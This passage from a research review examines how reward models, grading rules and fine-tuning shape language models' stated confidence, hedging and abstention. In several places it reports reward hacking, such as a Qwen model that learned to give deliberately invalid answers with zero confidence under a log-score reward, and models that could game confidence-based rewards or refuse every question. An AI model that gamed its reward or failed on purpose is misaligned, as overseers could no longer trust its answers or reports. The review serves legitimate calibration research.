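Before the correction, the three Skywork models scored the plain version above the hedged one at least 95% of the time, both when they could identify the correct answer and when they couldn't. If reward models had learned when hedging is warranted, they would score the plain version higher in the first case and the hedged version higher in the second, so the last two columns would differ a lot. These models instead give hedged wording lower scores almost regardless of whether doubt is warranted, and a language model trained on their scores would mostly learn to avoid that wording.

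The one exception is the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong options. It scored the plain version higher in 85% of cases when it ranked the question correctly, but in only 24% when it didn't. So ordinary preference training can produce something closer to a rule about evidence, at least on one kind of question.

To correct the penalty, Fein and colleagues average the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtract the average over plain ones, and scale the result to a unit vector p. They then remove that direction from every activation h before the model computes its score:

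h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This correction removed nearly all of the penalty and left average accuracy on a general test of reward models at 70.1%. A single direction defined only by wording therefore accounts for most of the penalty, which supports the view that the penalty was mainly a response to wording. The correction also revealed some sensitivity to evidence. Skywork-Qwen-8B now scored the plain version higher in 70% of cases when it ranked the question correctly and in 50% when it didn't. On school mathematics, though, it still scored the plain version higher in 61% of the cases it ranked wrongly.

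The study tested only the reward model. It did not train a language model on the corrected scores to see whether that model would hedge in better places. A reward model's difficulty with a question is also only a rough guide to how uncertain another model should be about the answer.

### Rewards and stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested two public models, each before and after preference training. They asked the models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before the training and clustered near the top of the scale after it.

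They then appended a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to answers from a test set for reward models. When two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer.

Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias causes the overconfidence, but their own experiments complicate that explanation. They trained models with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, and the ordinary version of that training included no prompts that asked for confidence. The reward model would have had few confidence scores to favour, yet the trained models were worse calibrated than before. Either an assured manner learned in ordinary answers spreads to the scores models give when asked, or training inflates those scores in some other way,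 for instance by concentrating the model's outputs on fewer answers. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Leng and colleagues tested two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that a chosen answer scores higher with high confidence and a rejected one scores higher with low confidence. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence figure, scores the bare answer as r, and compares r with a running average m of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the new reward is

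r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

Across six question sets and two base models, both corrections generally gave lower calibration error than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. For Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, PPO-M cut the ECE by 6.4 points. Adding confidence prompts to training while keeping the original reward model worked less well, so changing the reward contributed to the improvement.

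These corrections show that feedback can push a stated confidence figure in the right direction, but they rely on whether an answer resembles what raters like. PPO-C's running average also covers all sorts of prompts, so a model could get higher rewards just by stating low confidence on the kinds of question where its rewards are usually low. It would then be using the track record described earlier. The tests also measured only stated figures, so they don't show whether "I think" appeared in better places in ordinary answers.

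Newer reward models may handle such figures a little better than they handle hedges. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the label each reward model scored highest correlated with whether that model got the question right. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. Fully removing the confidence directions from the model with the highest correlation cut it to 0.13, so removing its bias towards confident labels apparently removed useful information too.

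### No credit for "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong grading instead affects whether a model answers at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam with no negative marking. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher average score than "I don't know".

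They checked ten popular benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so on this argument a model that guesses has an advantage over an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that using the same scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning often worsens calibration.

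The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

"I don't know" still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. (The preprint mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.) *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with a penalty of 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 99%.

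The earlier example shows how much this changes. The model got 45 of 50 capitals right and 15 of 50 screenwriters.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Score if it answers all 100 questions | Score if it answers only the capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 0 |

Guessing at screenwriters earns a model 15 extra points when there is no penalty, but loses it 20 when the penalty is 1. In every row, though, a model can get the better score just by recognising the topic. Penalties therefore make it worthwhile not to answer when appropriate, but they don't ensure that a model learns to detect its own errors.

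*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

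This pair illustrates the incentive well, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower score, so the incentive doesn't fully determine what developers release. The argument explains what grading rewards, but to measure how much of today's guessing the grading has caused, researchers would need to compare models trained under different grading rules.

Right-or-wrong grading gives a model a reason to answer rather than abstain, but no reason to sound sure of its answer. A grader that looks only for the right date will normally accept "I think it was 1912" as readily as "It was 1912". If models state their guesses flatly, the cause is more likely their preference training or the text they learned from. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining is a simplification, and say that evaluations should also handle phrases like "I would guess".

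### Telling the model the penalty

The *Nature* paper also tests how four frontier models from late 2025 respond when the question states the scoring rule. The rule offers partial credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to penalising errors. The paper also tests a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. The table shows average scores per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

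| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when they had the rule. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher.

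Such a result could arise because a model overestimates its chance of being right, or because it has a fair estimate and fails to act on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) raises the first possibility about its own scoring rule, which is the same rule on a different scale. The paper notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows its true probability of success.

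There is evidence for the second reason too. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions despite high uncertainty, even as the penalty rose, and their average scores fell below zero. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer did not fix this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes a condition that isolates the decision by giving the model a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, so the model only has to compare two numbers.

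The wording of a prompt also affects how often a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models could ask for help with a multiple-choice question by choosing a fifth option. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B did so less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%, and only 34% of the time above that. The researchers then tried 20 other phrasings, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%, where a model should practically always ask for help. A model that had learned a general rule for weighing its confidence against the stakes should not depend so heavily on how the rule is phrased.

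Stated penalties are also limited because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Without one, a model would have to infer from context how serious a mistake would be, and good behaviour under a stated rule doesn't show that it can.

### Feedback that produces too much hedging

Feedback can also teach a model to hedge too much. If a judge deducts points for false claims but not for vague ones, the model can protect its score by making everything vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, guards against this. It counts words such as "possibly", "seems" and "might be" in each caption, allows a number that depends on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by e^−0.1, about 0.905, for each one beyond the allowance. Five excess hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value.

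This discourages blanket hedging, but the count doesn't depend on whether a particular detail in the image is unclear. A model could satisfy it by hedging a few details at random. Like the raters' mild dislike of "I think", the count affects how much the model hedges, but other parts of the reward have to determine where.

A reward model can also learn to favour hedges by accident. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, the harmless control dataset averaged 6.05 hedge words per chosen answer and 4.43 per rejected one. The reward model trained on it still preferred harmful answers in 9.5% of test pairs. The researchers suspect that the imbalance in hedging caused this, because the harmful answers in the test set contained more hedges on average. But the chosen answers in the control set were also longer and had more exclamation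 marks, so the evidence is weak.

Correcting a penalty on hedges can also overshoot. After Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from the reward model Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it scored the hedged version of a correct MMLU answer above the unhedged version in 37% of cases where it had ranked the question correctly, up from 0.5%. A language model trained on those scores would sometimes get a higher reward for hedging a correct answer than for stating it plainly.

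Heavy penalties for errors carry a similar risk. The four frontier models would have scored better at penalties of 3 and 9 points by never answering, so a model trained on that score could improve quickly by refusing every question, including those it would get right. To score higher than that, it has to identify which answers are worth the risk, and a penalty alone doesn't provide that information.

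## Can models learn to state confidence from labelled examples?

Labelled examples can give a model some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers measure how often a model is right, write a matching confidence level such as "61%" after each of its answers, and fine-tune the model to imitate the result as it would any other text.

Lin and colleagues believed their 2022 experiment was the first in which a model expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's abilities there differ so much from a person's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz, but was much worse at questions like "2 × 3 × 7 = ?". It therefore couldn't give well-calibrated answers just by copying how confident people sound about sums.

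### One label for a hundred sums

The test suite contains 21 arithmetic tasks, from addition to naming a prime number. Most are divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format ("1000" or "1,000"). The training set, called Add-subtract, covers seven of the tasks, including addition, subtraction, rounding and number sequences, which have 109 sub-tasks in total. Lin and colleagues made the labels for each sub-task in three steps.

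1. Generate 100 random questions and record GPT-3's answers.
2. Work out the share of these answers that are correct.
3. Attach this share, as a whole percentage, to all 100 answers.

In their slides, Lin and colleagues show one of the resulting examples. GPT-3 correctly answers "23 − 22" with 1, and the label is 91%, its accuracy on this type of question. If it got 91 of the 100 questions right, its nine wrong answers are also labelled 91%. In another example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the label is 19% because it got most questions of that type wrong.

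Within a sub-task these labels are perfectly calibrated, and no other single figure would have a lower Brier score. If 91 out of 100 answers are right, the score is 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.08. A model that could spot the nine wrong answers could get close to 0, but training on these labels would move its stated confidence back towards 91% for every answer.

Lin and colleagues noticed this conflict and illustrated it with a hypothetical sub-task of two questions. GPT-3 gets one right, so both answers are labelled 50%. A model that wrote 100% after the right answer and 0% after the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score but would fit the labels poorly. They therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when the fit to the labels was still improving but the Brier score on individual answers was not. This weakly suggests that GPT-3 had some information about individual answers, and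 that more training on these labels would have removed it.

### Results on new kinds of arithmetic

Two test sets differ from the training set. Multi-answer has questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and GPT-3 gets far more of these right than it does on the training set. Multiply-divide has multiplication, division, remainders and percentages, and is slightly harder than the training set. The researchers kept GPT-3's original answers and scored only the confidence.

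They compared the fine-tuned model with three alternatives. The first was the probability GPT-3 gave to the tokens of its own answer, which needs no training. For the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict whether each individual answer was correct, and took the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. The third was a constant, set to the confidence value that scored best on the training set.

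The Brier scores below are multiplied by 100. Calibration error is in percentage points and is calculated like ECE, except that every group contains the same number of answers. Lower is better for both.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, writes a percentage | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
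| Fine-tuned, writes one of five words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The paper gives two sets of scores for its fine-tuned model because it tests two versions. Its main results are for the version that writes percentages (22.0 and 15.5), while its comparison with simpler explanations uses the version that writes words (29.0 and 12.7).

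On Multi-answer, the model fine-tuned to write percentages had roughly half the error of the constant. The published scores imply that the constant was about 26%, while GPT-3 was right on about 57% of these questions, so the constant was 31 points too low. The fine-tuned model's confidence was still too low. In the slides, it gives only 45% to the answer 518 when the question asks for any number smaller than 621.

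On Multiply-divide, the same model scored 15.5 against the constant's 15.3, and its calibration error was more than twice the constant's. Lin and colleagues describe this as matching the constant, and point out that a constant should do well here because the difficulty barely changes from the training set. But that doesn't explain why the model failed to beat it, since accuracy still varies a lot between sub-tasks, and token probabilities scored 10.4 with no training.

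A stricter comparison uses the best constant for each test set, which someone could choose only after seeing the results. A constant's Brier score is the best constant's score plus the square of its own calibration error, so the best scores are 0.341 − 0.311² = 0.244 for Multi-answer and 0.153 − 0.085² = 0.146 for Multiply-divide. The percentage version beats the best constant only on Multi-answer, and the word version only on Multiply-divide. Beating it requires confidence to vary with correctness within the test set, so each version clearly shows some of this variation on only one set.

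Lin and colleagues also trained the model on Multiply-divide and tested it on the other two sets. On Add-subtract, the percentage version scored 17.0 and the constant 20.1. On Multi-answer, it scored 36.3 and had a calibration error of 40.7 points, about the same as the constant's 39.5. GPT-3 got more than half the questions right in few of the Multiply-divide question types, so training labels above 50% were rare. The researchers also suspect that the fine-tuned model can write a figure such as "96%" only if that exact figure appeared in the labels. If so, it had few ways to express high confidence, even if it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

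### What had GPT-3 learned?

One explanation Lin and colleagues considered for GPT-3's success on Multi-answer was that it had simply learned to write out the probability of its answer's tokens. They rejected this because the fine-tuned model did much better on Multi-answer than those probabilities did, and because the two did well on only some of the same Multiply-divide sub-tasks.

Multi-answer is an unfair test of token probabilities, though. Hundreds of numbers are smaller than 621, so GPT-3 may give 518 a low probability even though it is correct. On Multiply-divide, where each question has one correct answer, token probabilities were a better guide than stated confidence. So GPT-3 was probably not copying token probabilities when it stated its confidence, but it also failed to make full use of the useful information in them.

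The model might instead have learned simple signs of difficulty, such as longer numbers. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on three features of each question: the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe on a related GPT-3 model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a question and its answer.

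| Brier score × 100 | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, writes one of five words | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Three simple features | 29.7 | 17.7 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 14.0 |

The features did clearly worse on Multiply-divide, but on Multi-answer they practically tied with the word version. The percentage version beat them there, with 22.0 against 29.7 (lower is better). The classifier was also at a disadvantage because it had never seen an operation like "name any prime". A language model can recognise that a new question resembles easy ones by many signs that weren't among the listed features. The conclusion is more cautious in the slides than in the paper, ruling out only the "heuristics we tested".

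Lin and colleagues took the probe's success as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had features related to its own uncertainty. But an embedding also encodes the type of arithmetic problem, and GPT-3's accuracy depends heavily on the type. A probe could therefore do fairly well by recognising only the type.

Their best evidence comes from GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. They put up to 50 labelled examples in the prompt, drawn afresh from the training set for every test question. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model. Fifty examples can't include even one from each of the 109 sub-tasks, so GPT-3 could hardly have learned a whole table of accuracies from them. It must have relied on something it already had. (The confidence in this test was a weighted average of the five most probable tokens, which is smoother than any figure the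 model would write.)

The model could already have had either a sense of which sums are hard or some signal about its own answer. The experiment can't separate the two, because the labels never distinguish right from wrong answers to the same type of sum, and the scores pool all types together. In the terms used earlier, the labels teach a track record. If the model also used a signal about its own answer, as Yax and colleagues later found in other models, the labels didn't train it to.

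The larger claim in Lin, Hilton and Evans's paper is about honesty. They call a model honest if it can put everything it represents internally into words without misrepresenting it. They accept that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, but think this unlikely if it is calibrated on diverse questions. All of their questions were arithmetic, which weakens the claim. When they posted the paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum, one of them guessed that their training would not help a model forecast real events.

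### "John" works as well as "low"

For the word version, Lin and colleagues divided the probability scale into five equal bands and gave each band a word. They first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", then the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". The names worked very slightly better, so the scores for the word version are from the test that used them.

The model had been trained on many uses of "low" and "high" before fine-tuning, but this gave it no advantage. It learned a five-symbol code, including the order of the symbols, from the examples. The estimate of how likely an answer is to be right therefore seems to be separate from the words used to express it. This is encouraging in one respect, because a model with a usable estimate could presumably learn to express it in other words.

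It also limits what the experiment can show about hedges. Training a model to write "sam" after a doubtful sum gives no reason to expect it to write "I think" in an ordinary answer. Even a model trained with the word "low" may have learned it as an arbitrary symbol. GPT-3 apparently gave only percentages it had seen in training, which suggests that it treated the figures in a similar way. The names might have worked less well with fewer examples, because the model would have had to rely more on what the words already meant. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* tests hedging phrases more directly by fine-tuning models on natural hedged sentences.

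### Teaching "I think" and "I'm sure"

Zhou and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary phrases. They put about 50 trivia questions with answers into davinci's prompt, and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. To teach an expression of certainty, such as "I'm sure", they added it after answers with a probability above 0.5 and added nothing after the others. To teach a hedge, such as "I think", they added it only to answers with a probability below 0.5. They then tested the model on 100 new questions.

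| Phrase taught | Accuracy with the phrase | Accuracy without it | Entropy with the phrase | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 73.8% | 82.9% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Certainty expression | 79.9% | 78.9% | 0.46 | 0.62 |

After davinci learned to hedge, its hedged answers were wrong more often than its plain ones. After it learned to express certainty, its accuracy was about 79% with or without an expression of certainty, so the expression didn't help a reader judge whether the answer was right.

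Both lessons require the model to judge whether a probability is above or below 0.5, so a model that had learned this rule should do equally well at either. One explanation for the difference is that "I'm sure" keeps some of its associations from pre-training text, where people often use it while asking for help. The difference may also be partly chance. Zhou and colleagues used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well the phrases matched the probability of the model's top token. The best hedge scored 0.56 and the best certainty expression 0.53, against 0.45 for random guessing, so the model learned neither lesson well.

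The entropy columns show how evenly the model spread its probability over its five most likely tokens. The spread was more even with hedges and less even with certainty expressions, as it should be. By the definitions used here, the certainty expressions were slightly faithful, because they carried some information about the model's uncertainty, but poorly calibrated, because they carried none about its accuracy.

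It is surprising that about fifty examples achieved so little here, since fifty were enough for Lin and colleagues' arithmetic. Trivia questions have fewer visible signs of difficulty than sums do, and the phrases already have established uses, unlike "john" or "19%". The experiments differ in both respects, so they don't show which matters more.

Accuracy also depended on where the examples put the phrase. It was 63% when the phrase came before the answer ("I think it's Paris") and 80% when it came afterwards ("Paris. I think"). Lin and colleagues put the answer first in their examples, which also lets a model base its confidence on that answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that teaching models only to hedge when unsure could be safer than teaching them to express certainty, since people already rely too much on AI systems.

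### From types of question to single answers

A label that described the particular answer would be more informative. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post asked why Lin and colleagues had not scored each stated probability against whether the answer was right. One of the researchers replied that this would have required reinforcement learning, because the model writes its confidence as text.

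The reader had half-suggested a way around this. If a model can choose between confidence levels c₁, c₂ and so on, and gives them probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, its average Brier penalty on one answer is

q₁(c₁ − y)² + q₂(c₂ − y)² + …,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody has to sample a confidence level to calculate this, so ordinary training can reduce it directly. Over many answers that are right with probability p, the penalty is lowest when the model gives all of its probability to the level closest to p.

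*ConfTuner* (2025) uses a training objective of this kind. It trains models on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and tests them on that set and four others, which cover school mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions. This is a much wider shift in subject than from addition to division. Across three base models, ConfTuner generally had a higher AUROC and a lower ECE than competing methods, including on the four new sets.

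Another option is to have the model answer each question several times and use the share of correct answers as the label. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, after publicly registering the plan and success criteria. Before training, Gemma stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 test questions from TriviaQA, although only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a linear probe on its activations reached up to 0.837, so the activations contained far more information about whether its answers were right than its stated confidence did.

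To make the labels, Cacioli had Gemma answer 2,000 other trivia questions ten times each. The label was 5% if none of the ten answers was right, 95% if all were, and something in between otherwise. The paper calls this self-consistency, but the method counts correct answers, which requires an answer key. If Gemma answered "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, the label would be 5%, whereas a label based on agreement alone would be near 100%.

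### The planned result on Gemma

The plan included only questions on which Gemma's most frequent answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including all 729 that Gemma had never answered correctly. Of the remaining 1,107, 963 had the label 95%, so Gemma could match most of these labels by writing 95% every time.

Training failed on every measure. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, near-maximum confidence became slightly more common, at 98.4%, and accuracy fell to 49.6%. These results met the criteria Cacioli had registered for stopping the project.

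### The unplanned rescue

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, leaving everything else unchanged. This step was not part of the plan, and Cacioli presents the results as exploratory.

| TriviaQA test questions | Before training | Planned training | Unplanned, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
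| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of Gemma on the same questions and answers but shuffled the labels among them. This copy fitted its labels equally well in training, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501. So the improvement came from the link between the labels and the questions, and practice at writing varied percentages was not enough. (The paper also gives the improvement as 0.168, with a 95% interval from 0.132 to 0.203, although the two AUROCs in the table differ by 0.220.)

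Gemma wrote 95% on 498 of the test questions and 5% on 494. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both figures were too extreme by about 18 points. In effect, Gemma had learned to write 95% for "probably right" and 5% for "probably wrong", which is unsurprising because 85% of its training labels were one of those two figures.

The paper describes the training as compressing ten samples into a single statement of confidence. It compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the samples themselves, but the probe's best AUROC, 0.837, is a fairer comparison. The 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten samples are correct, which requires the answer key. It therefore doesn't show that sampling would give a user nearly perfect warnings, and it is a poor measure of what training lost.

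The drop in accuracy complicates the result, because the model was rating different answers from before. It might have become better at judging answers, or it might have switched to answers that are easier to judge. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping GPT-3's answers fixed. Training on false answers is unlikely to have caused the drop, since accuracy fell just as far under the planned version, which excluded questions whose most frequent answer was wrong. Confidence training can change other behaviour too. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), models fine-tuned on confidence labels checked their own work in 20% of outputs, compared with under 1.5% for models that were only prompted.

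Cacioli also warns that Gemma may have learned the surface features of questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Those features would work well as predictors on the test questions, which came from the same collection as the training questions. On MMLU, the exam-style test, which was not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. We would expect roughly this result if Gemma had learned only those features, though a weak signal of its actual errors would give a similar one.

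Gemma's accuracy on MMLU apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after training. Because it had trained only on trivia, a change in the format of its answers seems a more likely cause than a gain in knowledge, and Cacioli lists this among the possible explanations. Cacioli needed a different program to read the new format. That program could read only 66 of the shuffled copy's 498 answers, so that copy is a poor control here.

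### Labels from inside the model

The recovered result comes from one small model and one training run, and it remains unconfirmed until someone repeats it with the filter left out from the start. A 2026 preprint from the same project, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, instead uses the output of a linear probe as the label, which gives graded values rather than values clustered at the two extremes.

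After this training, the confidence stated by models with 7 to 32 billion parameters separated right answers from wrong ones 91–115% as well as the probe did. On two sets of factual questions outside the training data, the AUROCs were 0.757 and 0.834.

However, some of the preprint's best results, including some on its largest models, come from reading the probabilities the model gives to the possible confidence tokens. This method worked in cases where the written confidence did not, but it would not help a user who sees only the text.

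Researchers also use labelled examples to prepare models for reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that rewards for accurate confidence can act only on confidence values that the model produces. If a model writes near-maximum confidence almost every time, as Gemma did before training, there are hardly any low values to reinforce. The paper's method, CalibSFT, therefore uses supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to change which confidence values the model tends to write.

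## Does rewarding accurate confidence work on new tasks?

Confidence labels describe answers that a model gave before training. Reinforcement learning can instead score each stated confidence against the answer the model has just given, so the training target stays up to date as the model improves. This requires a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the highest average score for stating the true chance of being right. Nearly all the experiments below train models to express confidence as a number rather than a phrase, and they use models with at most 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

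### Why an accurate figure earns the most

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. On average it comes to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.24, and stating 95% gives 0.36.

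On its own, this penalty creates a bad incentive. An answer that is sure to be wrong costs nothing if the model gives it a confidence of 0, so a model could avoid every penalty by writing nonsense. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for each correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

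At q = p this equals p², which rises with p, so the model gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

Not all proper scoring rules work this way. The log score gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It also rewards q = p, but its penalties have no upper limit, so a single point for correctness can't always outweigh them. At p = 0.3, an answer with accurately stated confidence earns 0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.7 log 0.7, or about −0.31, on average, which is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and stated with confidence 0.

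| Chance of being right, stated accurately | Brier penalty alone | RLCR | Log score plus a point if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a model scores higher by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Raising the bonus from 1 point to 5 would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite bonus would remove the incentive.

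### A model that learned to fail on purpose

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small guessing game. Each round has five options with unknown probabilities. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, sees up to five past draws and predicts the next one. It can instead give an invalid answer, −1, with confidence 0. With so little evidence, even the best guess is often more likely to be wrong than right.

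After training on 10,000 rounds with the Brier version of the reward, the model guessed correctly 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log version, it answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0, and its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

The prompt in this game explicitly offered the invalid answer. On real questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs, the log version didn't collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the Brier version's 62.1% and 0.03. The researchers suspect that collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. It may also depend on which answers the model generates, since a model that hasn't been told about the invalid answer may rarely give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

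### What correctness-only training does to confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding them only for correct answers, which does nothing to discourage high confidence in a wrong answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics this way and tracked its confidence on problems from a 2024 competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but the calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

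They explain this by noting that the reward is highest when all of the model's probability is on correct responses. Training therefore tends to concentrate the outputs, and on an unfamiliar question the model can be just as concentrated on a wrong answer. (Their proof puts the optimum on a single response, but any mixture of correct responses would earn as much.)

The stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model carried almost no information. On HotpotQA, the model's accuracy was 63.0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, almost exactly its error rate, as happens when a model states close to 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was higher before training, at 0.53, but only because it got fewer answers right. On six other datasets, where training hardly changed accuracy, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

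### Training on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third came with both paragraphs needed to answer the question, a third with one and a third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The training procedure, GRPO, sampled 32 responses to each question and made those with above-average rewards more probable.

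One question was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but the relevant paragraphs had been removed. The RLCR model wrote that he had appeared in French and Italian films but that the text didn't give his nationality, and answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. The correctness-only model asserted that he was American.

The table compares the two models with the starting model. It also includes a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, which learned to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

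| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
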